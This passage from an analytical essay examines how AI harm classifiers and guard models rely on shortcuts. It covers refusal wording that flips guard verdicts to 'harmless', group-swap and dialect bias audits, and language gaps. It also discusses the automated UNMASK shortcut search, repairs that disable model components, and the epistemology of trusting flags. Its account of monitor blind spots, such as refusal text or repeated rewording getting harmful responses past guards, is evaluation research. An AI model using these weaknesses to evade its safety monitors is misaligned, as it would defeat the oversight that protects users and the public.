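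The harm verdicts seem to have changed only some of the time because the guards misclassified the whole response as a refusal. Five of the guards label refusals separately, and that label changed in only 19% to 66% of the cases in which the harm verdict did, depending on the guard. A reviewer who used the label to check whether refusal wording had influenced the verdict would often have got the wrong answer.

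The two Nemotron guards, at about 5%, were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the controls. They were trained on AEGIS2.0 or data derived from it. The developers of AEGIS2.0 had added 5,200 harmless responses, many of which offered other help, explained the danger or changed the subject. None of these was a harmful response containing a refusal, so refusal wording may still predict "harmless" in that data. But the extra variety may have made the guards less sensitive to refusals, because they had to learn other signs of harmlessness too.

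This fits the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and in other parts of their training, and Feng and colleagues didn't retrain any of them on corrected data. Size also seems to matter. The smaller Llama Guard 3 was almost three times as easy to flip as the larger one, which would be hard to explain by data alone if both learned from the same examples.

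### Suppressing the shortcut

Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. They gave every attention head and neuron a gate that could be on or off, and looked for a setting that separated normal behaviour from the shortcut. With the gates as set, the guard should behave as it normally does. With every gate reversed, it should make the mistakes that refusal wording causes. They chose the gates to minimize

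10 × L(normal) + L(shortcut) + 10 × L(size)

L(normal) is the first version's error in reproducing the guard's usual outputs, and L(shortcut) is the reversed version's error in reproducing the mistaken ones. L(size) grows with the number of components assigned to the shortcut. For most guards, the researchers used 300 examples of flipped verdicts and 150 ordinary responses, half of them refusals. GuardReasoner needed a different comparison because it writes its reasoning before its verdict. The researchers then permanently switched off the components assigned to the shortcut, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total.

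The average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and on test responses from AEGIS2.0 it fell from 20.4% to 4.1%. The guards still detected genuine refusals about as well as before. The 3.4% average is slightly below the 4.2% flip rate that the control sentences produced in the same guards before the repair, so on average little of the refusal effect seems to be left. The two GuardReasoner models were exceptions, with flip rates of 11.7% and 8.5%.

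The repair may have harmed ordinary performance more than Feng and colleagues suggest. They conclude that performance was broadly unaffected, since the average F1 score barely moved, from 75.3 to 75.0. But average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, and with F1 nearly flat, a rise that large means precision fell. Each guard judged 1,406 harmless responses in the test set. The published figures imply that the seven guards together made 366 false positives before the repair and 566 after it. The smaller Llama Guard 3 went from 79 to 168.

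Some of the improvement may therefore come from the repaired guards being more likely to flag anything. Lowering a guard's threshold would also make its harmful verdicts harder to flip. A useful control would be to lower each original guard's threshold until it produced as many false positives as the repaired version, then repeat the test of adding refusals.

### Swapping the group in a statement

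Bias audits often use the same method, changing the name of a group. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that words naming a group could become false signals of toxicity if they appeared too often in abusive training examples (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

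In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four recent language models to detect hate speech. They tested the models with 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a collection of test statements, filling each template with seven groups in turn. Every model scored at least 95% on HateCheck when its accuracies on hateful and harmless statements were averaged. Yet changing the group changed the verdict in 10.5% of the 325 hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

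To see which groups were affected, Wang and Song compared the share of hateful statements a model missed for each group with its average for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 missed 8.3 percentage points more of the statements about women, and DeepSeek missed 4.4 points more. The only other clear difference was for immigrants, where Hy4 missed 2.9 points more.

The models also wrote rationales, but swapping the target group gives better evidence of what affected the verdict. When Hy4 passed a hateful statement about women, it often described the statement as an expression of personal dislike, while it described the same words about another group as an attack on that group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates with a missed statement about women. However, being personal was evidently not enough to make Hy4 pass a text, since all four models wrongly labelled 24 attacks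 on individuals or unprotected targets as hate speech.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. It doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 wrote in some rationales that immigrants were not on the list. The definition clearly affected some verdicts, but Hy4 could cite it without applying it evenly.

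A fair objection is that swapping groups can also change how a statement reads. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a reader might reasonably take the two differently. HateCheck still gives both the same label. Hy4 also missed some statements about women in general, to which the objection doesn't apply.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the excess for Black people fell to only 3.6 points on templates shared by all seven groups. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

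Audits that compare different comments can have the same problem. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) found that four commercial moderation services flagged comments about some groups more often than comments about others, with the largest gaps between sexual orientations. They partly accounted for how favourable each comment was to the group, but the comments could still have differed in many other ways.

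Achara and Chhabra also had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase political comments from Reddit. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the comments it had flagged before. The researchers found that 16 out of 100 harmful comments had become harmless, so loss of harm probably explains only a minority of the changed verdicts. But a paraphrase changes too much at once to show which feature the service had depended on.

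### Topics, dialects and reclaimed slurs

A classifier can also flag a harmless text because it associates the text with a particular topic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term. To test the effect of topic, the researchers put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments from news websites, saying that the comment came from a discussion of politics, work, Democrats or Republicans. As a control, they used a neutral introduction with the same structure.

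Compared with the control, the introduction about politics raised the false positive rate by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points in three older models. The one about Republicans raised it by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the one about Democrats by no more than 0.4. The largest effect is about 58 extra flags on 5,000 comments, so topic alone accounts for few false positives in this experiment. The introduction gives the models context that the original annotators didn't have, and some remarks may really be more hostile in a political argument. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't identify everything that drives the verdicts.

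Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that guards that read only prompts flagged more requests when the wording was blunter, even though the intent was the same.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that one open toxicity model scored texts in African American English 1.8 times as high on average as texts in Standard American English. An average doesn't show how many verdicts would differ, because that depends on the threshold. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a better design, with paired versions of texts in the two dialects. They found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on the African American English versions.

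Reclaimed slurs need a different comparison, one that keeps the word the same and changes its use. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, collected the verdicts of eight language models and moderation systems, along with the older Perspective API, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post. Agreement with the majority of annotators was low (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where zero is chance level), and lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities.

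WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so the slur may have been enough to trigger a flag however the post used it. But the posts differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate how the slur was used, and WildGuard's developers built it for conversations with chatbots. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, while WildGuard had only the post, so some of the disagreement comes from missing context rather than from the slur itself.

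Changing the policy improved the results of one guard, Google's ShieldGemma, which takes a written policy as input. Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, and ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the higher F1 score to lower probabilities overall, not to the guard distinguishing the two uses better, and warn that it may now miss more real abuse.

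### Comparing languages

Translating a text changes every word in it, so it is hard to isolate the effect of language by editing. Sabadin and colleagues instead tested whether each system could separate hateful from harmless statements within a language, then compared the results across eleven languages. The hateful statements contained no slurs or swearing. The harmless ones resembled hate speech but had another purpose, such as quoting it to object to it. Native speakers wrote or checked all the statements.

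PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, scored 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, on a ranking scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Individual native annotators scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure. Across five open systems and eleven languages, 51 of the 55 system-language pairs scored reliably below the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators themselves had labelled 55% of the harmless statements hateful.

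The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful statements in Hindi, compared with 9% in English. It flagged 20% of the harmless statements in Hindi, its lowest rate in any language, so reporting only false positives could give the misleading impression that Hindi speakers get the best treatment.

Chance can also produce apparent gaps between languages. If a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 statements per language, they should expect a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst results. The differences for Hindi and Arabic are much too large for chance to explain. A more serious limitation is that three of the five systems are designed to screen requests to chatbots, so hate speech is outside their main task. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds safety detection systems.

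Findings about which languages make chatbots unsafe also cannot substitute for tests of classifiers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in languages with little training data, but they were studying the models' own refusals.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

All these audits start from a researcher's suspicion about a particular feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate much of the search. Their method has five steps:

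1. A language model reads a sample of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. UNMASK runs the programs on the training data and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label more often than chance would predict. The link has to appear in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
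3. It looks at texts where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern with as little change as possible. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is still the same.
5. UNMASK measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label.

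The quantity in the last step is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut only if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically reliable. Average probability is a more sensitive measure than flip rate because it also registers changes that don't flip the verdict.

The edits are necessary because a classifier may not rely on a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten in the training data, yet neither classifier relied on it. They also tested BERT on film reviews, where none of the 13 patterns they could test, all words expressing approval or dislike, counted as a shortcut. This makes sense because an edit that keeps a review positive tends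 to replace one positive word with another, which should hardly change the score.

On Civil Comments, UNMASK found ten patterns linked to the toxicity labels. Six contained words for identity groups, and together these covered six of the eight groups that annotators had marked in the data, although UNMASK had no access to those annotations. The others included derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Both classifiers depended on all ten patterns when the edits removed several at once, and BERT depended on nine when the edits removed one at a time.

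A classifier can be right to depend on a pattern. Derogatory language is often what makes a comment toxic, so we can call it a shortcut only if we are confident that the edited comments are still toxic without it. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, which is good but leaves room for some false discoveries. An edit can also change other properties of the text along with the pattern, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what the pattern contributes.

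To weaken the shortcuts, the researchers retrained the last layer of each classifier on data in which every pattern appeared equally often with each label. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of identity group and correct label, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that relied on hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% with BERT. Both classifiers are small and old, and the texts are reader comments, so the method may not work as well on a current guard model.

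### What is left after a repair

BERT's overall accuracy on the comments fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%, so the repair closed a little over two fifths of the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy, leaving about 19 points. Undiscovered shortcuts could explain some of the remaining gap, but so could mislabelled comments, or comments about some groups that are harder to judge. UNMASK can find only patterns that someone could write as a short program. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes shortcuts based on topic or style, which are among the most likely for a classifier of dangerous biology or chemistry.

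We also don't know what WildGuard's correct verdicts depend on after its repair. Its F1 score rose slightly, from 75.9 to 76.3, which is good evidence that its ordinary performance didn't depend on the shortcut. But the verdicts could depend on the instructions that make a response dangerous, on the response's vocabulary, or on the form of its sentences, which some probes respond to. The repaired guard also still misses 28% of the harmful test responses, and Feng and colleagues don't identify why.

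Good results on one kind of edit are weak evidence of good results on another. MiniMax was the most consistent of Wang and Song's four models when they swapped groups, with verdicts that varied in fewer than 1% of the hateful templates. But it also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to oppose it. Swapping groups could not have exposed this error, because MiniMax made it at similar rates for every group.

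## Whether a learned correlation can justify a verdict

Repairing one shortcut doesn't show what the rest of a classifier's verdicts depend on. A sceptic might conclude that none of them deserves belief, for the following reasons:

1. A harm classifier learns only correlations between features of texts and the label "harmful".
2. A correlation is not a reason to think that a particular output is harmful.
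3. A verdict is justified only if the process that produced it had a reason for it.
4. So no harm classifier's verdict is justified.

The argument needs step 3 because a reviewer could otherwise find a good reason in the output for a verdict that the classifier reached without one.

### What a classifier can learn from labels

Step 1 describes training accurately, except for the word "only". Training rewards a classifier for predicting labels, regardless of what its predictions depend on. But the features that make outputs harmful also correlate with the label, so a classifier that learns correlations may learn to respond to those features.

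A feature can be related to harm in at least three ways:

| Relation to harm | Example | Effect of deleting it from a harmful text | Texts from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the text harmful | Working steps for growing a dangerous pathogen | Removes the harm | Still goes with harm |
| Reliably indicates harm | A remark that nobody must find out | Leaves the steps as dangerous as before | Still goes with harm |
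| Goes with the label only in the training data | The form of a question | Leaves the harm as it was | No longer goes with harm |

Secretive remarks and question form are both shortcuts, because neither makes a text harmful. Of the two, only a secretive remark is evidence of whether a new text is harmful. If harm is shapeless, no list of harm-making features will be complete, but each harmful output will still have features that make it harmful.

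High accuracy on familiar data can't show which kind of feature a classifier has learned. One probe discussed earlier was almost perfect on familiar prompts but missed every harmful prompt in HarmBench.

### When a correlation is a reason

A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, even though it doesn't cause one. Similarly, a secretive remark may be a reason to think an output is harmful, even though it isn't what makes the output harmful. Step 2 is therefore false of correlations that hold for new texts, though it is true of those that hold only in the training data, since they carry no information about other texts.

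Even a dependable correlation may be a weak reason for a verdict. Suppose secretive remarks appear in 40% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. In a training set with 1,000 outputs of each kind, 400 harmful and 10 harmless outputs contain such a remark, so 98% of the outputs with one are harmful. Now take a million ordinary outputs, of which 100 are harmful. About 40 harmful and 9,999 harmless outputs contain such a remark, so only 0.4% of the outputs with one are harmful. An output with such a remark is still about 40 times as likely to be harmful as the average output, but it is almost certainly harmless.

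Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes a case in which high accuracy seems to justify nothing. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the authorities. The network scored 0.954 at telling the groups apart, on a ranking scale where guessing scores 0.5. As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán argues that no level of accuracy would justify calling someone a criminal based on facial traits alone. What counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to either.

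This seems too strong. If facial traits did predict convictions among new people in new photographs, they would be some evidence, although using them might still be unjust. A better objection is that Wu and Zhang didn't show that the correlation would hold elsewhere. Their check makes it unlikely that the network would have scored well on arbitrary labels, but the network might still have responded to some difference between the two sets of photographs that has nothing to do with crime. Background knowledge gives us some idea of whether a correlation will hold elsewhere. We can see why incubation temperatures might go with dangerous protocols in new texts as well as old ones, but nobody has a similar explanation for question marks.

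Some features predict a label even though people can't interpret them. For example, changes to a photograph that are invisible to a person can make an image classifier give it a different label. In one experiment, researchers trained a second network only on photographs altered this way, using the new labels, which looked wrong to people. The network then classified ordinary photographs correctly, which suggests that the invisible features carry real information and aren't just noise.

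Such a feature could also be an artefact, a regular pattern that arises from how an instrument interacts with the world. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, which can mislead a listener into thinking the horn has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed. A harm classifier that relies on a pattern nobody can describe may work well for years and then give wrong verdicts in conditions nobody could have predicted. Such a pattern also can't serve as an output feature, since no one can check for it in the text. It can support a verdict only to the extent that tests show the classifier is accurate.

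### Reliability without inner reasons

Whether accuracy could be enough on its own depends on step 3. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observes that we regard beliefs from sight, memory and careful reasoning as justified, but not those from wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization. He concludes that reliability makes the difference, since the first group of processes mostly produces true beliefs and the second often produces false ones. On this view, a belief can be justified even if the believer can't give a reason for it, as when someone remembers a fact but has forgotten the evidence. A justified belief can also be false, because the process doesn't have to be perfect.

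Goldman's theory covers processes inside a person's mind, and a harm classifier may not have beliefs. The theory can still apply to a reviewer who sees a flag and comes to believe that the output is harmful. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) similarly apply reliabilism to computer simulations, whose calculations are often too complex for anyone to follow. On their view, computational reliabilism, we can trust a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They discuss four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results are robust, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

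Durán has since extended the view to machine learning. For a harm classifier, the evidence might include error rates on recent traffic, tests with edits that should not change the verdict, attempts by skilled attackers to fool the classifier, and a check by biologists that the labels fit the policy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes such evidence as providing "defeasible reasons" to use an output in deciding what to do, meaning reasons that further information can take away.

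Reliability in one place may not carry over to another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had done well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Similarly, a harm classifier that is reliable in English may not be reliable in Hindi.

Step 3 also fails for a simpler reason. Goldman distinguishes between a belief that someone holds justifiably and a claim that would be suitable for them to believe, given what they know. The classifier that flagged a nerve gas recipe did so because of a chemical name found in school textbooks. A chemist who reads the recipe and sees that the method would work has an excellent reason to think the verdict correct, regardless of why the classifier flagged it.

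### Which error rate counts

When nobody has read the output, the reviewer has to rely on the classifier's record, but it is hard to say which record applies. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates it with Smith, who looks out of a window one sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind his belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple in good light, and each has its own error rate.

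For harm classifiers, the choice can reverse the answer. Suppose that 100 outputs in a million are harmful and the classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

How reliable the process is depends on how it is described. As "giving a verdict", it is right 99% of the time, which sounds like enough to justify believing it. As "flagging an output", it is right so rarely that a reviewer who believes every flag will be right in 95 of 10,094 cases, or about 0.9%. The verdict "harmless" is right more than 99.999% of the time.

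The narrower description is the relevant one here because the reviewer knows that the classifier flagged the output, and relying on the overall 99% would ignore that information. The overall figure is also unimpressive, since a classifier that passed everything would be right 99.99% of the time.

In general, if a share π of outputs is harmful, then

precision = recall × π / [ recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π) ]

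With these figures for recall and π, most flags would be correct only if the false positive rate were below 0.0095%, or about one harmless output in 10,500. Anthropic's blended system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, which is equivalent to 500 flags per million outputs. If 100 of those million outputs were harmful, at most 20% of the flags could be correct, even if the system caught every harmful output. The real share of harmful traffic is unknown.

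A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a second classifier with the same error rates reads only the 10,094 flagged outputs. It would flag about 90 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, so 47% of its flags would be correct. A third such classifier, reading only the outputs the second flagged, would raise this to about 99%. The improvement will be smaller with real classifiers, which often learn from similar data or from each other's labels and so tend to make some of the same mistakes. A person who reads the output can use other kinds of reasons, so human review is probably a better way to get an independent check.

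The same reasoning suggests looking at still narrower groups, such as flags on Hindi texts about virology with scores above 0.9. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Beebe, is to keep dividing the cases until further division makes no difference to the error rate. This is sensible advice, but taken too far, it produces groups of one, in which the classifier is either always right or always wrong. Long before that, each group will contain too few checked examples for anyone to know its error rate. In practice, the best available record is for the narrowest relevant group that someone has tested properly.

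### Evidence that the classifier is reliable

Reliabilism seems too lenient toward the reviewer. Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but most people feel that he isn't justified in holding it. A reviewer who trusts an untested classifier that happens to be excellent is in much the same position.

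Reliabilists have several replies to the case of Norman, but for harm classifiers it seems best to accept the objection and require evidence of reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people responsible for a computer system must assess whether it is trustworthy, rather than assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

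The evidence also has to come from somewhere other than the classifier. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver named Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate. Each time it reads "full", she believes it and notes that the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Her procedure could never have revealed an error, because her only evidence about the tank was the gauge. A company would repeat Roxanne's mistake if it counted every flag as a stopped attack and then cited that count as proof that the classifier works. Testing a classifier against labels from another model trained on the same data is a milder version of this mistake.

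### Defeaters and changed conditions

Good evidence that a process is reliable may not justify relying on it in a particular case. Goldman describes a man called Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that year. His memories are accurate, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents, so he is no longer justified in believing what he remembers. Philosophers call information like the parents' story a defeater. To handle such cases, Goldman adds the condition that a belief is justified only if no other reliable process available to the person would have led them to give it up.

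In experiments that added refusals to harmful responses, some guards performed much worse than their general record. Someone who knows this, and sees a refusal in a response that such a guard has judged "harmless", can't rely on the general record to justify that verdict.

Faithful explanations can matter for the same reason, even if justification doesn't require them. Suppose an operator removes the word "kill" from a flagged answer about stopping a computer process, and the flag disappears. The flag depended on a word that has nothing to do with harm in this answer, so the classifier's record on flags in general is poor evidence about this one. A sensible cause would be weaker evidence for the flag than this irrelevant cause is against it, because a classifier can respond to the right kind of passage and still be wrong about it.

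Conditions can also change after a test. The philosopher Matthew Frise points out that a process may be more reliable at one time than another, as weather forecasting is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, and it isn't obvious which period should count. A change in traffic alone can change how often a classifier's flags are correct. If the number of harmful outputs per million in the example rose from 100 to 10,000, perhaps during an organized attack, the unchanged classifier would flag 9,500 harmful outputs and 9,900 harmless ones, so about 49% of its flags would be correct.

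Attackers undermine "harmless" verdicts more directly. Suppose a classifier catches each version of a harmful request with 95% probability, independently of the others. Someone who tries 100 versions has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts aren't independent, but a text that someone reworded until it passed is still not a random sample of the texts that pass. Goldman considers measuring reliability only in environments that nobody has manipulated, to deal with an imaginary demon who makes wishful thinking come true. Measurements of a harm classifier's reliability need to include manipulation, because the classifier has to handle people who try to evade it.

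### Whether justification needs an explanation

Medicine offers some support for relying on tested correlations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. But surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. Someone who insisted on an explanation would have rejected aspirin and accepted the surgery. More generally, *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes the widespread belief that opaque algorithms present a special "black box problem". It treats interpretability as a means to ends such as justification, which people can sometimes reach without it.

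The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a clinical trial of aspirin measures whether the pain goes away, while tests of harm classifiers almost never measure whether an output hurt anyone. They measure agreement with labels from annotators or other models. Strong results therefore justify believing that the labellers would call a flagged output harmful. Concluding that the output is actually harmful requires a separate argument that the labellers were right.

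A test also has to match the question the classifier is used to answer. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. But using it to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in serious danger. Likewise, a classifier trained to detect what a company wants to block may do that very well but still be a poor guide to what is dangerous.

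Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a position between requiring explanations and dismissing them. On this view, opacity in medical systems is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a system works beyond the cases it learned from, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. This seems about right for harm classifiers too. An operator who doesn't know which correlations a classifier uses will struggle to predict where it will fail, and so to choose which tests to run.

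The person whose text the classifier flags may have a claim to an explanation regardless of any of this. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases this claim on "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and challenge mistakes. In large institutions that they can't realistically avoid, they can do none of this without knowing what the rules are and why those rules apply. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who was rejected for a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants wouldn't have known what to do with so little evidence.

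Vredenburgh doesn't require an explanation of how the algorithm calculated each result. When the Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare debts, it spread people's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for seasonal workers. Once campaigners publicized this general method, people could correct mistakes in their own cases. For a harm classifier, the equivalent would be the relevant rule and the reason it applies to the output. A reviewer could supply both without knowing what affected the score, unless the output lies in the safety margin and breaks no rule.

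Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people usually have no right to most kinds of explanation, including an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh's argument also has limited force for an ordinary blocked chat, since it applies only when the stakes are high and the institution is hard to avoid. It is stronger for a scientist whose work depends on one system, or for someone who loses an account. But even if the right exists, it doesn't support the sceptical argument, because a company could have excellent grounds for believing that an output is harmful and still treat the user unfairly by refusing to share those grounds.

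### Conforming to a rule and following it

Conforming to a rule means doing what it requires, for whatever reason, while following a rule means doing so because the rule requires it. A driver whose old van can't go faster than 30 miles an hour conforms to a 30-mile-an-hour limit without following it. If the council lowers the limit to 20, a driver who was following the old limit will slow down, but the van's driver will carry on as before.

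A classifier trained on examples derived from a policy, like Anthropic's biology classifier, conforms to that policy because the policy shaped its training. But if the developer edits the policy without changing the classifier, it will keep behaving as before.

The training examples also don't determine which rule the classifier has learned to conform to. "Flag any protocol for growing a listed pathogen" and "flag any protocol for growing a listed pathogen, unless it is in Welsh" give the same verdict on every training example if none of them is in Welsh. Perfect accuracy on those examples, or on a test set that also contains no Welsh, is equally good evidence for both rules. Developers can rule out some rules with more varied tests, but any finite set of tests will fit many rules that differ on some untested case.

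A guard model that is given the policy may follow it, or may ignore it and rely on what it learned about harm in training. An operator can test this by changing one rule and rerunning the guard on the same texts. If the guard follows the policy, its verdict should change on every text whose correct label depends on that rule, and on no others. ShieldGemma only partly met this standard, because the added sentence permitting reclaimed slurs also lowered its estimates for derogatory uses.

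For a single verdict, conforming to the rule is enough, because anyone who compares the output with the policy can be justified in believing that the output breaks a rule. Following the rule matters more in untested cases, because a classifier that applies the rule is more likely to handle them correctly. It also matters to users who try to stay within a published policy. If the classifier conforms to a slightly different rule, they can meet every requirement of the policy and still be blocked.

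### Blocking an output that is probably harmless

The sceptic might accept all this and point out that companies act on flags that are nearly always wrong. That can be reasonable if missing a harmful output is much worse than blocking a harmless one, as with the output that was harmful in 2% of its uses. Comparing the harm from these two errors also gives a general threshold for acting on a flag.

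Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, C_fp the cost of flagging a harmless output, and C_fn the cost of passing a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and passing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives p × (C_fp + C_fn) > C_fp, so the company should flag when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

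If a needless block and a missed harmful output are equally bad, the threshold for blocking is a 50% probability of harm. If the missed output is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose 1,000 outputs each have a 2% chance of being harmful. Passing them all would let through about 20 harmful ones, for a loss of 1,980 units. Flagging them all would block about 980 harmless ones, for a loss of 980, so flagging is the better policy. But anyone who believed "this output is harmful" of each one would be wrong about 980 times, so that belief is unjustified. The justified belief is that each output has a 2% chance of being harmful, and that this is high enough to block it. The software may use the label "harmful" for both claims, but they require different evidence. Believing that a single output is harmful requires reasons that make harm likely, while the policy requires a good estimate of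 p and a defensible weighting of the two kinds of error.

A classifier's score is usually not a good estimate of p. Suppose a classifier learned from data in which half the texts were harmful, and its scores are accurate probabilities for such data. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that a text is harmful. In traffic where one output in 10,000 is harmful, those odds must be multiplied by 1/9,999, which lowers the probability to about 1%. That may barely reach the threshold for blocking. The calculation assumes, optimistically, that harmful texts look the same in traffic as they did in training, and that harmless texts do too.

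Averages can mislead too. In the base-rate example, the classifier blocks 9,999 harmless outputs to stop 95 harmful ones, which is worthwhile overall if missing a harmful output is more than about 105 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring flagged outputs include 90 of the harmful ones, and the other 5,094 include only 5. Blocking the lower-scoring group is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a needless block. A company that looked only at the average could be blocking thousands of outputs for little benefit.

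The threshold also depends on what the company does with a flag. If closing an account does 99 times as much damage to an innocent user as blocking one answer, and prevents no more harm, the threshold rises from 1% to 50%. The same verdict can therefore justify blocking an answer but be far too weak to justify closing an account.

The weakest part of the rule is the estimate of C_fn. If missing a harmful output is a million times as bad as a needless block, the threshold falls to about one in a million. Under the rule, the company should then block even an average output from the example, which has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. To avoid this, C_fn should include only the harm that the block would prevent. If the same instructions are in any university library, blocking them prevents very little harm, however terrible their misuse would be.

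## What people are told when an output is flagged

A company can have good reasons for blocking an output and still tell the user almost nothing about them. A user who asks why may want to know what caused the score, which rule the text broke, or what they can check in the text. Most deployed systems return a short code, usually to the app's developer, who decides what the user sees.

### Codes, scores and severity levels

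A block without an explanation is the least informative response. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* includes a complaint from a user who received a notice that the model's safeguards had "flagged something in this session". The notice didn't identify which message, file or search result was responsible, and a session can contain dozens of messages.

Meta's Llama Guard 4, a guard model from 2025 that anyone can download, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a code for each category that applies. S9, for example, stands for indiscriminate weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Each code refers loosely to a rule but doesn't identify a passage in the flagged text.

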